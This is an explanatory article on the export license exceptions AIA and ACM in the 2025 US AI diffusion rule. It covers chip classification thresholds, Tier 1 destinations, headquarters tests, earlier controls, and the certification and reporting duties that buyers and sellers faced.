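# License exceptions for AI chip exports to allies and chip manufacturers in the 2025 AI diffusion rule

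## What export rule did the two exceptions apply to?

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), known as the AI diffusion rule, required a license to ship the most advanced AI chips to any country. It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of commercial and dual-use goods. The rule also created two exceptions that allowed some of these shipments without a license. License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) covered buyers in 18 foreign destinations that BIS considered low-risk, and License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) covered companies that develop, produce or store the chips.

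Most chip shipments to allies needed no license before 2025, so AIA mainly softened a requirement introduced in the same document. The common description of AIA as replacing a slow system of case-by-case licenses is mostly wrong. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded most of it on November 19, 2026. ACM survived, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

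### Shipments and permissions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply to more than shipments out of the United States. In the EAR, *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as a shipment out of the United States, and treats it as an export to its final destination even if the goods pass through other countries on the way. *§ 734.14 Reexport* covers shipments from one foreign country to another, and *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* covers changes of end user or end use within a single foreign country.

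Nvidia designs the H100, a data center chip, in California, and TSMC makes it in Taiwan. Sending an H100 from Taiwan to a data center in Germany is a reexport. If the German owner then sells the chip to another firm in Germany or changes its end use, that is an in-country transfer.

The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to goods that foreign plants make with certain US technology, software or equipment, so it can cover a chip that never enters the United States. Its coverage of advanced chips had depended on their destination. In the AI diffusion rule, BIS extended that coverage to advanced chips bound for anywhere in the world. Without that change, a worldwide license requirement would have missed much of the chip trade between Taiwan and other countries.

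To find out whether any of these movements needs a license, the exporter first finds the item's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), the code that determines which controls apply to it, and then checks the destination, the recipient and the intended use. If it doesn't, the exporter ships the item as "no license required" (NLR). If it does, the exporter looks for a license exception, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Part 740* describes as an authorization to ship, under stated conditions, items that would otherwise need a license. If no exception is available, the exporter applies to BIS for an individual license and waits for a decision.

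Exporters can ship goods under either NLR or a license exception without applying for a license, but an exception carries more obligations. An exporter who uses one certifies that the shipment meets all of the exception's conditions, enters its code on the export filing and keeps records of the transaction. BIS can also suspend or revoke an exception without notice. An NLR shipment has no such conditions to meet, though the EAR's bans on particular end users and end uses still apply. Moving from NLR to AIA therefore meant more paperwork for chip sellers with allied customers.

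### Which chips the rule covered

The worldwide requirement applied to chips in ECCN 3A090.a, a category that BIS drew up in October 2023 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip falls into it in either of two ways:

- its total processing performance (TPP) is 4800 or more; or
- its TPP is 1600 or more and its performance density is 5.92 or more.

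TPP is the EAR's measure of computing power. It equals the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's data sheet puts the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second on dense matrices, meaning without the speed-up the chip gets from skipping zeros. So:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

That is more than three times the 4800 threshold. Multiplying by bit length makes the result depend less on the choice of precision. At 8 bits the H100 does roughly twice as many operations per second as at 16 bits, but the bit length is half as large, so the product is nearly the same.

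Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters. The rule uses it to cover smaller chips that are powerful for their size and that a buyer could connect in large numbers. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2000 is well under the first threshold, but 3A090.a still covers it if its silicon is smaller than about 338 square millimeters.

Computers and circuit boards that contain such chips are classified under 4A090.a. Some equally powerful hardware is listed elsewhere in the control list because of another feature, such as encryption, and BIS marks those entries with the suffix ".z". Below, "covered chips" includes all of these. The worldwide requirement did not cover less powerful chips, in ECCN 3A090.b, which needed a license only for certain groups of countries.

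### The worldwide requirement and BIS's reasons for it

The two exceptions applied to section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) of the EAR. The AI diffusion rule amended that section to require a license to export, reexport or transfer covered chips "to or within any destination worldwide." BIS placed a similar worldwide control on the model weights (the numerical parameters a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed AI models.

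BIS observed that training the most advanced models takes very large clusters of these chips. Its earlier controls aimed to keep even small numbers of chips out of particular countries. It now wanted control over large quantities going to any other country, and it gave two main reasons why only a global requirement would work.

One reason for the worldwide requirement was to prevent diversion. BIS cited "credible open-source reporting" that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries without controls to buy restricted chips, though it named no companies and gave no quantities in that passage. The other reason was to give the government "visibility into the locations, end users, and end uses" of advanced chips, including some knowledge of where large clusters were being built and who controlled them. Where the risk was low, BIS could use the requirement to attach conditions to a sale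 without blocking it.

The diversion argument fits sales to allies only loosely. Since October 2023, a company headquartered in China had needed a license to buy these chips anywhere in the world, so the purchases BIS described were already controlled. A global requirement would help mainly by making such a buyer harder to disguise, because every buyer would have to account for itself in some way. BIS argued that some risk of theft or diversion remains even when the customer is trustworthy and the country is an ally with good export controls. But the visibility argument is probably stronger for a German or Japanese buyer, and BIS described the effect on such buyers as "minimal changes".

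### How the rule sorted destinations

BIS sorted destinations into three groups by its estimate of the risk. The highest-risk group was Macau and Country Group D:5, the destinations under a US arms embargo, including China (which includes Hong Kong for this purpose), Russia, Iran and North Korea. For this group, BIS kept its existing policy of presuming it would deny any application. In the 18 low-risk destinations, buyers could use AIA, and BIS would presume approval if a sale still needed an individual license. The middle group was everywhere else, including Poland, India and Brazil. A small-order exception, Low Processing Performance, let a buyer there receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. For larger orders, BIS would presume approval until the country reached a cap of 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 to 2027, about 50,000 H100s, and deny applications after that. Data center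 operators that passed a security review could become validated end users and build bigger clusters under separate limits.

Commentators call the low-risk group Tier 1. The official list, in paragraph (a) of supplement no. 5 to part 740 of the EAR, includes the United States and 18 other members. Twelve are European: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six are Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Some law-firm summaries wrongly leave out France or Australia.

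Trade Compliance Resource Hub, which gives the full list, calls the foreign members "18 allied countries", but the label is loose. Ireland is militarily neutral and the United States has no formal alliance with Taiwan, while Poland and Portugal, which belong to both NATO and the European Union, are not on the list. BIS said it looked for governments that had taken measures against diversion, and for an environment in which firms would use advanced AI in ways that served the interests of the United States and its partners, rather than for treaty ties.

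### The two exceptions and the headquarters test

AIA, in section 740.27 of the EAR, let exporters ship covered chips without a license to a buyer in a Tier 1 destination if the buyer and its ultimate parent company were also headquartered in one. The buyer had to sign a certification about what it would do with the chips. A separate branch of the exception covered model weights.

License exception ACM, in section 740.28, allowed chips to go to private companies almost anywhere outside Country Group D:5 and Macau if the purpose was to develop, produce or store such chips. It did not cover using the chips, for instance to train an AI model.

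Both exceptions contain a headquarters test, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters as well as where the goods are going. Without it, a Chinese company could order chips through a subsidiary in Japan. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026), buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau still need a license under BIS guidance, wherever they are. That requirement predates the AI diffusion rule, so the decision not to enforce the rule left it in place.

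The test differed between the two exceptions. AIA required a company to come from a place on the list, while ACM only required that it not come from D:5 or Macau. A firm in Germany whose ultimate parent was in Singapore could not receive chips under AIA, because Singapore was not a Tier 1 destination, but it could receive them under ACM if its business was packaging or testing chips. A German company's data center in Brazil would also fail AIA, because of its location. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan would fail both. The test also explains why the list of export destinations includes the United States. Otherwise, an American company's data center in Sweden could not have used AIA.

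A buyer like the Singaporean firm in Germany would have needed an individual license for chips it meant to run. Its German address put the application under the presumption of approval, but its Singaporean parent put it under the policy for countries with caps, and the regulatory text did not specify which prevailed.

### What section 740.2 adds

To use a license exception, an exporter must satisfy the exception's own terms and comply with section 740.2 of the EAR, which sets restrictions on all license exceptions. Paragraph (a)(9)(ii) of that section covers advanced chips going to certain higher-risk groups of countries, or to a buyer anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in D:5 or Macau. For these exports, the exporter may use only the exceptions that the paragraph names, such as those for replacement parts and for the US government's own use.

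BIS put ACM on that short list without qualification. This mattered because ACM was meant for a supply chain that runs through places like Vietnam, which is in one of the restricted groups but not in D:5. BIS listed AIA for model weights only. It did not need to list AIA for chips because the paragraph did not cover ordinary chip sales to German or Japanese companies.

For sales outside the restricted groups, BIS closed off some older exceptions in other ways. It removed certain ".z" items from the exception for low-value shipments so that sellers could not use it to avoid the new volume limits and certifications. Another exception, for a broad set of countries known as Group B, covers only items that BIS controls purely on national security grounds. The worldwide requirement is based on regional stability, so the most powerful of these items did not qualify.

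BIS extended an older exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, to every destination except D:5 countries and Macau. This exception applies to powerful chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centers, such as those in top-end gaming cards. AIA therefore mattered most for chips built for data centers, which had no comparable way to avoid the new requirement.

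## Did AI chips sold to allied countries need case-by-case licenses before 2025?

Most shipments did not need a license. Before the AI diffusion rule, a seller could ship an H100 to a Dutch, Japanese or Taiwanese company as NLR (no license required). BIS had restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022 and again in October 2023, but neither rule required a license for ordinary sales to any of the 18 foreign Tier 1 destinations.

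A few shipments to allied countries needed a license or a license exception. Starting in November 2023, a company in the Netherlands with a Chinese parent needed a license. Some hardware with encryption features already depended on an older license exception, ENC, because the EAR controls encryption separately. But an ordinary allied buyer of data center chips did not have to wait for a license.

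The AI diffusion rule contains evidence that chips could previously be sold to allied countries without case-by-case licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security included a saving clause for goods already in transit on May 15, 2025, when companies had to start complying. The clause let shipments that had set out "without a license (NLR)" finish the journey on the old terms if they did so by June 16. Shipments with individual licenses would not have needed it.

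### October 2022: a license requirement for China

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created ECCN 3A090 for advanced chips and ECCN 4A090 for computers that contain them, with technical thresholds that differed from the later ones. The new license requirement applied to shipments to or within China, and the chips also came under existing anti-terrorism controls on Iran, Syria and North Korea. BIS planned to review applications for chips going to China with a presumption of denial, and it expected about 1,600 more license applications a year.

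The same rule tightened controls on 28 organizations in China that were already on the Entity List, a US list of organizations considered a risk to national security or foreign policy. They included several national supercomputing centers, some universities, and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii. BIS began requiring a license for a wider range of foreign-made goods whenever one of the 28 was a party to the transaction.

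An ordinary sale to an ally fell outside both parts of the rule. The new foreign direct product rule for advanced chips covered a chip made abroad only if the seller knew the chip was going to China, or into a part or computer going there, so it did not cover a chip that TSMC made in Taiwan for a German data center. In January 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to Macau, citing the risk that goods sent there would end up in mainland China.

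The chip requirement depended on where the chips were going, which left a gap. A Chinese company that was not one of the 28 could order chips through a subsidiary in Singapore, and the seller would not need a license.

### October 2023: more countries, and a headquarters test

The next rule took effect on November 17, 2023. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the chip requirement from China and Macau to three of the EAR's country groups:

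- D:1, countries that raise national security concerns;
- D:4, countries that raise concerns about missile technology; and
- D:5, countries under a US arms embargo.

It then excluded any country that also belonged to Country Group A:5 or A:6, the EAR's two lists of closer partners. Israel, for example, is in both D:4 and A:6, so chips going there needed no license under this requirement. BIS wanted to stop chips from being diverted through third countries, "particularly those with AI commercial and research ties to the PRC." It applied the foreign direct product rule to the countries covered by the license requirement, so the requirement also applied to chips made in Taiwan and sold to those countries.

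To cover foreign subsidiaries, BIS added a paragraph to section 744.23 requiring a license for advanced chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau, wherever the company operated. BIS gave the example of a Chinese cloud provider outside China. It relied on reports about foreign subsidiaries, similar to those it cited in 2025, and on reports of Chinese companies running data centers abroad.

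A seller needed this license only if it had "knowledge" that the chips were destined for such a company, though the EAR expects sellers to follow up on warning signs. A buyer that hid its Chinese parent could still receive chips as NLR (no license required).

### Checking the Tier 1 list against the country groups

Supplement no. 1 to part 740 of the EAR lists the members of each country group. None of the 18 foreign Tier 1 destinations was in D:1, D:4 or D:5 just before the AI diffusion rule. Seventeen were in A:5, and Taiwan was in A:6. Taiwan also appears in D:3, which concerns chemical and biological weapons, but the chip rules did not use that group.

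The license requirement therefore didn't apply to the 18 countries, even without the exclusion for partner countries. The exclusion would have protected any of them that BIS later added to Country Group D:1 or D:4.

Companies from many countries that BIS left off the Tier 1 list could also usually buy H100s in 2024 with no license required (NLR). These countries included Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and India, which were in A:5, and Singapore and Mexico, which were in A:6. The same was true of Brazil and Malaysia, which were in neither group but were outside D:1, D:4 and D:5. The AI diffusion rule changed much more for all these countries than for the Tier 1 destinations, because it put their larger orders under country caps or a validation program.

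### Where trusted buyers did need licenses

The clearest cases were in the Gulf. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman are all in Country Group D:4, so from November 2023 a seller needed a license to send them data center chips. The requirement depended on the destination, so an American cloud company needed a license even for a data center it owned and ran in Abu Dhabi. The slow licensing system that friendly buyers faced before 2025 applied to places like these.

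Manufacturing could also require export permission, because chips often cross several borders as different companies make, package and test them. Vietnam is in D:1, so from November 2023 an American designer needed permission to send finished chips to a Vietnamese plant for testing. Sending them to a plant in China had required permission since October 2022.

The October 2023 rule set the review policy for chip applications in section 742.6(b)(10)(ii):

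- **Destinations other than Macau and D:5:** presumption of approval, which covered the Gulf states and Vietnam.
- **Buyers in those destinations with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or D:5:** presumption of denial.
- **Macau and D:5:** presumption of denial, with no separate policy in that paragraph for American or allied companies operating there.

The second policy needs a small qualification for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, because the subsidiary's license requirement came from section 744.23, which has its own review standards. Read literally, though, section 742.6 covers the listed chips going to any destination outside D:5 and Macau, so the presumption of denial applies to that subsidiary too.

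The 2023 rule did not apply case-by-case review to chips. This is a third review policy in the EAR, with no presumption of approval or denial. It appears in the neighboring paragraph, (b)(10)(i), which covers certain chipmaking equipment going to D:5 countries or Macau and certain chip production technology leaving them. BIS would review those applications under the standards in section 744.23, or case by case if part 744 did not require a license. The 2022 rule also used case-by-case review for chipmaking items when the user was a plant in China headquartered in the United States or a partner country.

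Most buyers in allied countries did not need a license for AI chips before 2025. "Case-by-case" is also an imprecise description for those that did, because although BIS reviewed each application individually, as it does with any license, it started from a presumption of approval for Saudi and Emirati companies. The seller still had to apply and wait, and approval was not guaranteed.

### Earlier ways to ship without an individual license

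BIS had already created several standing permissions to soften its chip controls. ACM took over part of the function of one, the temporary general license for manufacturing, but did not change the others.

A temporary general license works like a license exception with an end date. BIS put the first one for advanced chips in supplement no. 1 to part 736, to run from October 21, 2022, through April 7, 2023. It let companies send chips to China for assembly, inspection, testing, quality assurance and distribution if the final customers were elsewhere. Companies headquartered in China could not use it. Before shipping, the exporter had to record the receiving company's name, full address and headquarters location.

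After that license expired, the 2022 rule required an individual license for the same work. BIS introduced a second temporary general license for chips on November 17, 2023. In the seven months between the two general licenses, an American company that wanted to test its most advanced chips in China faced a presumption of denial, even if it planned to sell all of them in the United States.

The second license covered the same kinds of work in all the countries where chips now needed a license, including China and Vietnam, and was due to expire on December 31, 2025. The chips had to be for final use outside those countries, by companies without a headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau. BIS's explanation of the rule excluded plants headquartered in any of the restricted countries, but the regulation itself, which is binding, excluded only those headquartered in D:5 or Macau. A Vietnamese-owned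 plant in Vietnam could therefore qualify.

License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), which also began in November 2023, covered the less powerful chips in 3A090.b and the non-data-center chips in 3A090.a. For sales to China and the rest of Country Group D:5, the exporter had to notify BIS at least 25 days ahead and wait for an answer. Sales to other restricted countries needed no notice. By January 2025, BIS had moved the sales that needed no notice into a separate exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), and kept NAC for sales to D:5 and Macau and to companies headquartered there.

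License exceptions NAC and ACA never covered the H100, because Nvidia designed it for data centers. The AI diffusion rule kept both exceptions when it added ACM, and for NAC it added questions about memory bandwidth and the size of any cluster the chips would join. NAC and ACA applied to certain kinds of chips, while ACM applied to certain kinds of work, so a maker of gaming cards with a plant in Vietnam might have been able to choose between ACA and ACM.

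In October 2024, BIS opened its validated end user program to data centers. BIS would vet an operator once, and suppliers could then ship to the approved sites without a license for each order. The program covered countries where chips needed a license, except those in Country Group D:5. It could therefore help a data center in Abu Dhabi, but not one in Amsterdam, where chips could already be shipped without a license.

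The AI diffusion rule split this program in two. Companies headquartered in Tier 1 destinations could apply for universal status, which let them build data centers almost anywhere outside D:5 countries and Macau. They could put no more than 25 percent of their total AI computing power outside Tier 1 destinations, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside Tier 1. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Operators elsewhere could apply for national status, which limited each company's computing power in each country. The limit rose from 633,000,000 TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to 5,064,000,000 TPP (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. ACM did not replace any part of this program, since it did not allow companies to train AI models on the chips.

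### How much of this work ACM took over

ACM overlapped with the second temporary general license in countries like Vietnam. The EAR's definition of "production" includes assembly, inspection, testing and quality assurance, so a plant that did this work under the temporary license could generally have done it under ACM, if no foreign government controlled the plant. Unlike the temporary license, ACM also covered chip development and had no end date. The AI diffusion rule did not amend part 736, so both permissions would have been available until the temporary license expired at the end of 2025.

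The temporary license allowed an American-owned plant in Shanghai to test chips for customers abroad, but ACM does not, because it excludes every D:5 destination, including China. Under the rules as they stood in January 2025, the plant's suppliers would have needed individual licenses from the start of 2026, with a presumption of denial.

Chips exported to Taiwan and Malaysia had not needed a license, so the temporary licenses never applied there and ACM did not replace them. Like AIA, ACM became necessary in those places only when BIS extended the license requirement worldwide. BIS said ACM was meant "to minimize the impact of this rule on supply chains." Because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, offsetting the new requirement was probably the larger part of ACM's role.

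### How minimal were the "minimal changes"?

BIS wrote that the rule "makes minimal changes" for Tier 1 destinations, because companies there could generally still get the most advanced chips without a license if they certified that they would follow the conditions. This is a fair description of the outcome for a Dutch company with a Dutch parent, which could buy H100s without a license application in 2024 and could have done so under License Exception AIA.

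The procedure changed more. In 2024 these sales needed no licensing paperwork. The seller classified the chip, screened the buyer, and put the export control classification number (ECCN) on the invoice, as the October 2023 rule required for these chips. Under License Exception AIA, the buyer also had to sign a one-time certificate about how it would use and resell the chips, and the seller had to state in writing with each shipment that it was relying on the exception. The added paperwork is a small burden for a large cloud company with a compliance department but a larger one for a distributor with hundreds of small customers.

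"Minimal" is least accurate for companies with ties to countries outside the list. In 2024, a German firm with a Singaporean parent could buy chips without a license, but under the AI diffusion rule it would have needed an individual license for any large order of chips it meant to run. BIS said "generally," which allows for such cases, but anyone who read only the list of countries could easily miss them.

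The table compares four shipments of H100s. It assumes that the Dutch, Taiwanese and Malaysian companies are privately controlled, have no foreign parent and meet the other terms of the exceptions.

| Shipment | Just before the AI diffusion rule | Under the AI diffusion rule |
|---|---|---|
| To a Dutch cloud firm, for its data center in the Netherlands | NLR | License required, but AIA available with a certificate from the buyer |
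| To a Taiwanese fab, for chip development or production | NLR | License required, but ACM available; AIA also possible with a certificate |
| To a Malaysian packaging plant, for assembly and testing | NLR, because Malaysia was outside D:1, D:4 and D:5 | License required, but ACM available; AIA not available |
| To a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm, for its data center | License required since November 2023; presumption of denial | License required; presumption of denial; neither AIA nor ACM available |

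## How did the exception for buyers in allied countries work?

License Exception AIA set no limit on how many covered chips a seller could ship to a qualifying buyer. The seller had to complete a few pieces of paperwork, and the buyer's one-time certificate limited what the buyer could do with the chips. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, has the full text of section 740.27 under the title *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*.

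Section 740.27 contains several drafting errors, and some of its paragraphs conflict with each other or with the preamble, the explanation that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published alongside the regulation. No company had to resolve these conflicts, because the government never enforced the AI diffusion rule, as BIS wrote in November 2026. But the conflicts affect how much work AIA would have made for sellers.

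### Who and what qualified

The buyer, its headquarters and its ultimate parent's headquarters all had to be in Tier 1 destinations. These could be different destinations, so a Dutch company's subsidiary in Japan qualified.

The location of companies in the middle of the ownership chain did not affect eligibility. If an American group owned its German subsidiary through a holding company in Switzerland, the subsidiary could still buy under AIA, even though Switzerland was not on the list. Section 740.27 did not define "ultimate parent company," so the eligibility of some joint ventures was unclear. If a French company and an Emirati investment fund each owned half of a data center business in Marseille, a seller could not tell from the section whether the business had an Emirati parent.

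AIA had no condition about government ownership, so a public university in Sweden or a national laboratory in Japan could use it. ACM was only for private sector end users.

The exception applied to exports, reexports and in-country transfers of covered chips and the computers that contain them. A day after publishing it, the Bureau of Industry and Security added a condition about who had designed the chip, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The condition applied to 3A090.a chips and some encryption items.

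AIA also covered related software and some related technology, meaning technical information such as designs and production methods. In the rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described AIA as covering chips and "associated software and technology," but the list in the regulation was narrower. It included technology for computers and encryption items but left out ECCN 3E001, which covers technology for developing or producing the chips themselves, and BIS did not explain why. The worldwide license requirement applied to that technology, so a designer that wanted to send the blueprints of a covered chip to a Dutch partner needed either ACM, which lists 3E001, or an individual license.

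### What the seller had to do

For a first sale of chips, the seller's duties came in this order:

1. Give the buyer the ECCN of each item. The seller did not have to repeat this for later shipments of the same item if the code was still accurate.
2. Obtain the signed certificate from the buyer.
3. For large quantities, email the certificate to BIS before the first shipment.
4. With each shipment, notify the buyer in writing that the goods were moving under AIA. The notice had to identify the shipment, and either list the items that AIA covered or state that it covered all of them. An email was enough.

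The certificate was required only for hardware. A seller that supplied software or technology under AIA had to provide only the ECCN and the written notice. In both cases, the seller had to keep its records for five years.

These steps gave BIS no chance to object before the goods left. Under AIA, a seller that had to send BIS a certificate could ship the chips the same day, whereas the older exception NAC required 25 days' notice.

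In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the seller's notice also had to include a statement to the buyer that "it has certified to the certification," without making clear whether "it" meant the seller or the buyer. The regulation, which is the binding text, did not require this statement. A cautious seller could have added a sentence to its standard notice to cover the point.

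### What the buyer promised

The certificate named the buyer, gave a general description of the items with their ECCNs, and ended with the name, title and signature of someone authorized to sign for the buyer. In between, the buyer acknowledged that the items would arrive under AIA and agreed that, unless BIS authorized it, the buyer would not:

- send or transfer the items to any end use or end user that part 744 of the EAR prohibits, such as a weapons program or certain organizations on the Entity List;
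- send or transfer them to any entity that was located or headquartered outside the Tier 1 destinations, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered outside them; or
- use them to rent computing power to any such outside entity for training AI models in ECCN 4E091.

The certificate's term for this kind of rental was "Infrastructure-as-a-Service" (IaaS). The customer runs its own software on the provider's machines over the internet, and the machines stay where they are. ECCN 4E091 covered the weights of closed models, whose developers have not published them, if training took 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations. If an H100 runs at 40 percent of its rated speed, which is an assumption about efficiency and not a figure in the rule, the amount of chip time needed to reach that total is:

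10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2.9 million days

That is about 8,000 H100s running for a year.

The limit on rental was much narrower than the limit on resale. A buyer could not sell even one H100 to a Brazilian company without BIS's permission, but it could rent thousands of them to the same company for running models or training smaller ones. The rental limit was the same for every outside customer, so the certificate did not restrict rentals to Chinese companies any more than rentals to Brazilian ones. BIS's November 2026 rule was the first to include a license requirement aimed specifically at data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

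The preamble and the certificate described the rental limit differently. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the buyer must not provide access "sufficient to train" a 4E091 model, while the certificate referred to access "for training" one. The preamble's wording would cover any rental with enough computing power to train such a model, even if the customer used it for something else. A Brazilian company that rented 8,000 H100s in Spain for a year to answer its customers' questions with an existing chatbot would have that much computing power. The rental would break the rule as described in the preamble, but not the promise that the Spanish provider had signed in the certificate. The signed promise is the better guide because it is all the provider agreed to.

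The certificate did not require the buyer to state where it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters. AIA depended on that location, so the seller had to find it out for itself. The buyer also did not have to give the number of chips, the address of the data center or the planned use. A certificate that met the minimum terms would have given BIS only the buyer's name, which is little of the visibility it wanted from the worldwide requirement. How far BIS could have relied on a buyer's own signature is a separate problem.

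### When the certificate had to go to BIS

Paragraph (c) of section 740.27 limited the duty to report to buyers receiving hardware with "a cumulative total processing performance (TPP) of 253,000,000." Using the H100's TPP of about 15,800:

253,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 16,000 H100s

BIS did not explain the threshold. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 16,000 H100s would take about six months to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so BIS may have meant to identify buyers that could train a 4E091 model on their own chips in a reasonable time. The threshold was also about nine times the yearly limit for small orders under the Low Processing Performance exception.

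Suppose a group of Danish universities ordered 4,000 H100s, its first purchase of covered chips. The order would total 63,200,000 TPP, a quarter of the threshold. The seller would provide the ECCN, collect the certificate and keep it on file, and send a notice with each shipment. Neither the seller nor the universities would have to send anything to BIS under paragraph (c).

If a Japanese cloud company ordered 20,000 H100s, the order would total 316,000,000 TPP. The seller would take the same steps as the Danish universities' seller, and would also email the certificate to BIS once, before the first shipment, with the subject line "AIA Certification." BIS would still have no formal step at which to approve or refuse the sale.

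The last sentence of paragraph (a) in the same section conflicts with this. It required the seller to obtain the certificate and submit it to BIS before any shipment of eligible hardware, with no threshold. Read literally, it would have required the Danish universities' seller to report too. Paragraph (c) does not clearly override that sentence, because the limit in (c) applied to "this reporting requirement," which could refer to just the requirement in (c).

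The threshold probably applied to all reporting. Otherwise paragraph (c) would have had almost no effect, since sellers would have had to send in every certificate anyway. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in the preamble that sellers would give it the certificate "for certain large orders." The agency estimated that the whole AI diffusion rule would add only 800 submissions of all kinds, including license applications. That would be low if sellers had to report every allied buyer of an advanced chip, although agencies' paperwork estimates are often rough. A seller that wanted to be safe could have sent in every certificate.

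Paragraph (c) of the section contains two drafting mistakes. It excused sellers from providing another certificate later if they gave the buyer "the notification described in (b)(4)," but paragraph (b) ends at (b)(3). BIS almost certainly meant (b)(3), which covers the written notice for each shipment. The same sentence excused sellers from having to "sign" another certificate, though the buyer signed it. Neither mistake would have mattered much, because paragraph (b)(2) already made the certificate a one-time document. BIS did not correct them when it amended the section on January 16, 2025, and they were still in the eCFR in August 2026.

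The word "cumulative" could have made the reporting deadline unclear when a buyer crossed the threshold over several orders. Suppose a Finnish company bought 10,000 H100s in June and 8,000 more in October. The October order would bring its total to 284,400,000 TPP, over the threshold, but paragraph (c) required the seller to report before the "initial" export, which had already happened in June. Reporting before the October shipment would have been sensible, but the text did not provide for it.

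If the company had bought the October chips from a different seller, neither seller would have supplied enough to reach the threshold. BIS had dealt with this problem in the Low Processing Performance exception by counting shipments from all sellers in a calendar year and making the buyer certify that it had not reached the limit. For AIA, BIS set no period and did not specify whether purchases from different sellers counted together. The certificate did not cover other purchases, so a seller might have had no way of knowing that its customer had passed 253,000,000 TPP.

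### The owner as ultimate consignee

The "ultimate consignee" had to sign the certificate. In most of the EAR, this term means the party abroad that receives the goods, but for AIA, BIS defined it as the entity that owns them. In a simple sale, the recipient and the owner are the same, but AI chips often have an owner, operator, landlord and user that are all different companies.

With leased servers, the leasing company owned the chips and signed. If a Dutch bank bought H100s and leased them to a Dutch hospital, the bank made the promises and the hospital made none. The bank could not lease the machines to a Singaporean company's branch in Rotterdam without permission, because that would be an in-country transfer and the bank had promised not to transfer them to outsiders. But a Dutch cloud provider could have rented the same company remote access to its H100s, since this provided computing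 power without handing over the machines, as long as the company did not use them to train a 4E091 model.

The definition also worked against some allied users. If a Swiss leasing company bought the chips for the Dutch hospital, the sale could not go ahead under AIA because the company, as the owner, failed the headquarters test, even though the hospital would have qualified as a buyer.

In colocation, a company puts its own servers in someone else's building and pays for space, power and cooling. Because the building's operator does not own the chips, it did not have to sign anything under AIA, and the location of its headquarters did not affect eligibility. An American company could use AIA to send H100s to a building in Frankfurt run by a Singaporean operator, whose staff would have physical control of the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged such arrangements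 when it revised the validated end user program in the same rule, noting that different parties may own a data center, guard it, own the chips and have access to them. In that program, BIS required the owner to identify the other companies involved and required a separate operator of the chips to have validated status of its own, but it put no similar terms in AIA.

A distributor that bought chips for stock became their owner, so it signed a certificate as the buyer. When it resold them to a customer in Germany, it became the seller and had to go through the same steps with that customer. A sales agent that never owned the chips could leave the paperwork to the manufacturer and the final customer.

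Distributors also made the threshold less informative. Suppose a distributor bought 30,000 H100s and resold 100 to each of 300 companies. The distributor's certificate would go to BIS because its purchases, at 474,000,000 TPP, exceeded the threshold. The 300 customers' certificates would stay in the distributor's files, so BIS would have the reseller's name but not the names of the companies using the chips.

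The buyer's ownership could also change. If a Saudi company acquired a German cloud provider a year after the provider bought chips under AIA, the provider could receive no more chips under the exception. The certificate did not require it to report the acquisition, and the chips it already had would still be in the same data center with the same user.

### Three companies with ties inside and outside Tier 1

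A Swiss company's subsidiary in Germany could not use AIA to buy chips for a German data center, because Germany was an eligible location but Switzerland, where its ultimate parent was based, was not. The subsidiary could receive about 1,700 H100s a year under the Low Processing Performance exception, but that limit covered the whole Swiss group because purchases by the ultimate parent also counted. If the group had already bought 1,000 H100s for Zurich, it could not buy another 1,000 for Frankfurt under this exception in the same year.

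For a larger order, the Swiss-owned company in Germany needed an individual license. Like the Singaporean-owned firm there, it came under two review policies, one with a country cap and one without. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's summary of the rule, the policy without a cap applied to exports to Tier 1 countries, and the caps applied to "all other exports." On that reading, the company's German address would have kept its order outside the caps. This reading is more workable because BIS planned to count the chips it licensed to each destination against that destination's cap, and it had no reason to keep a count for Germany. Both policies started from a presumption of approval, so the choice between them would have mattered only once a cap was full.

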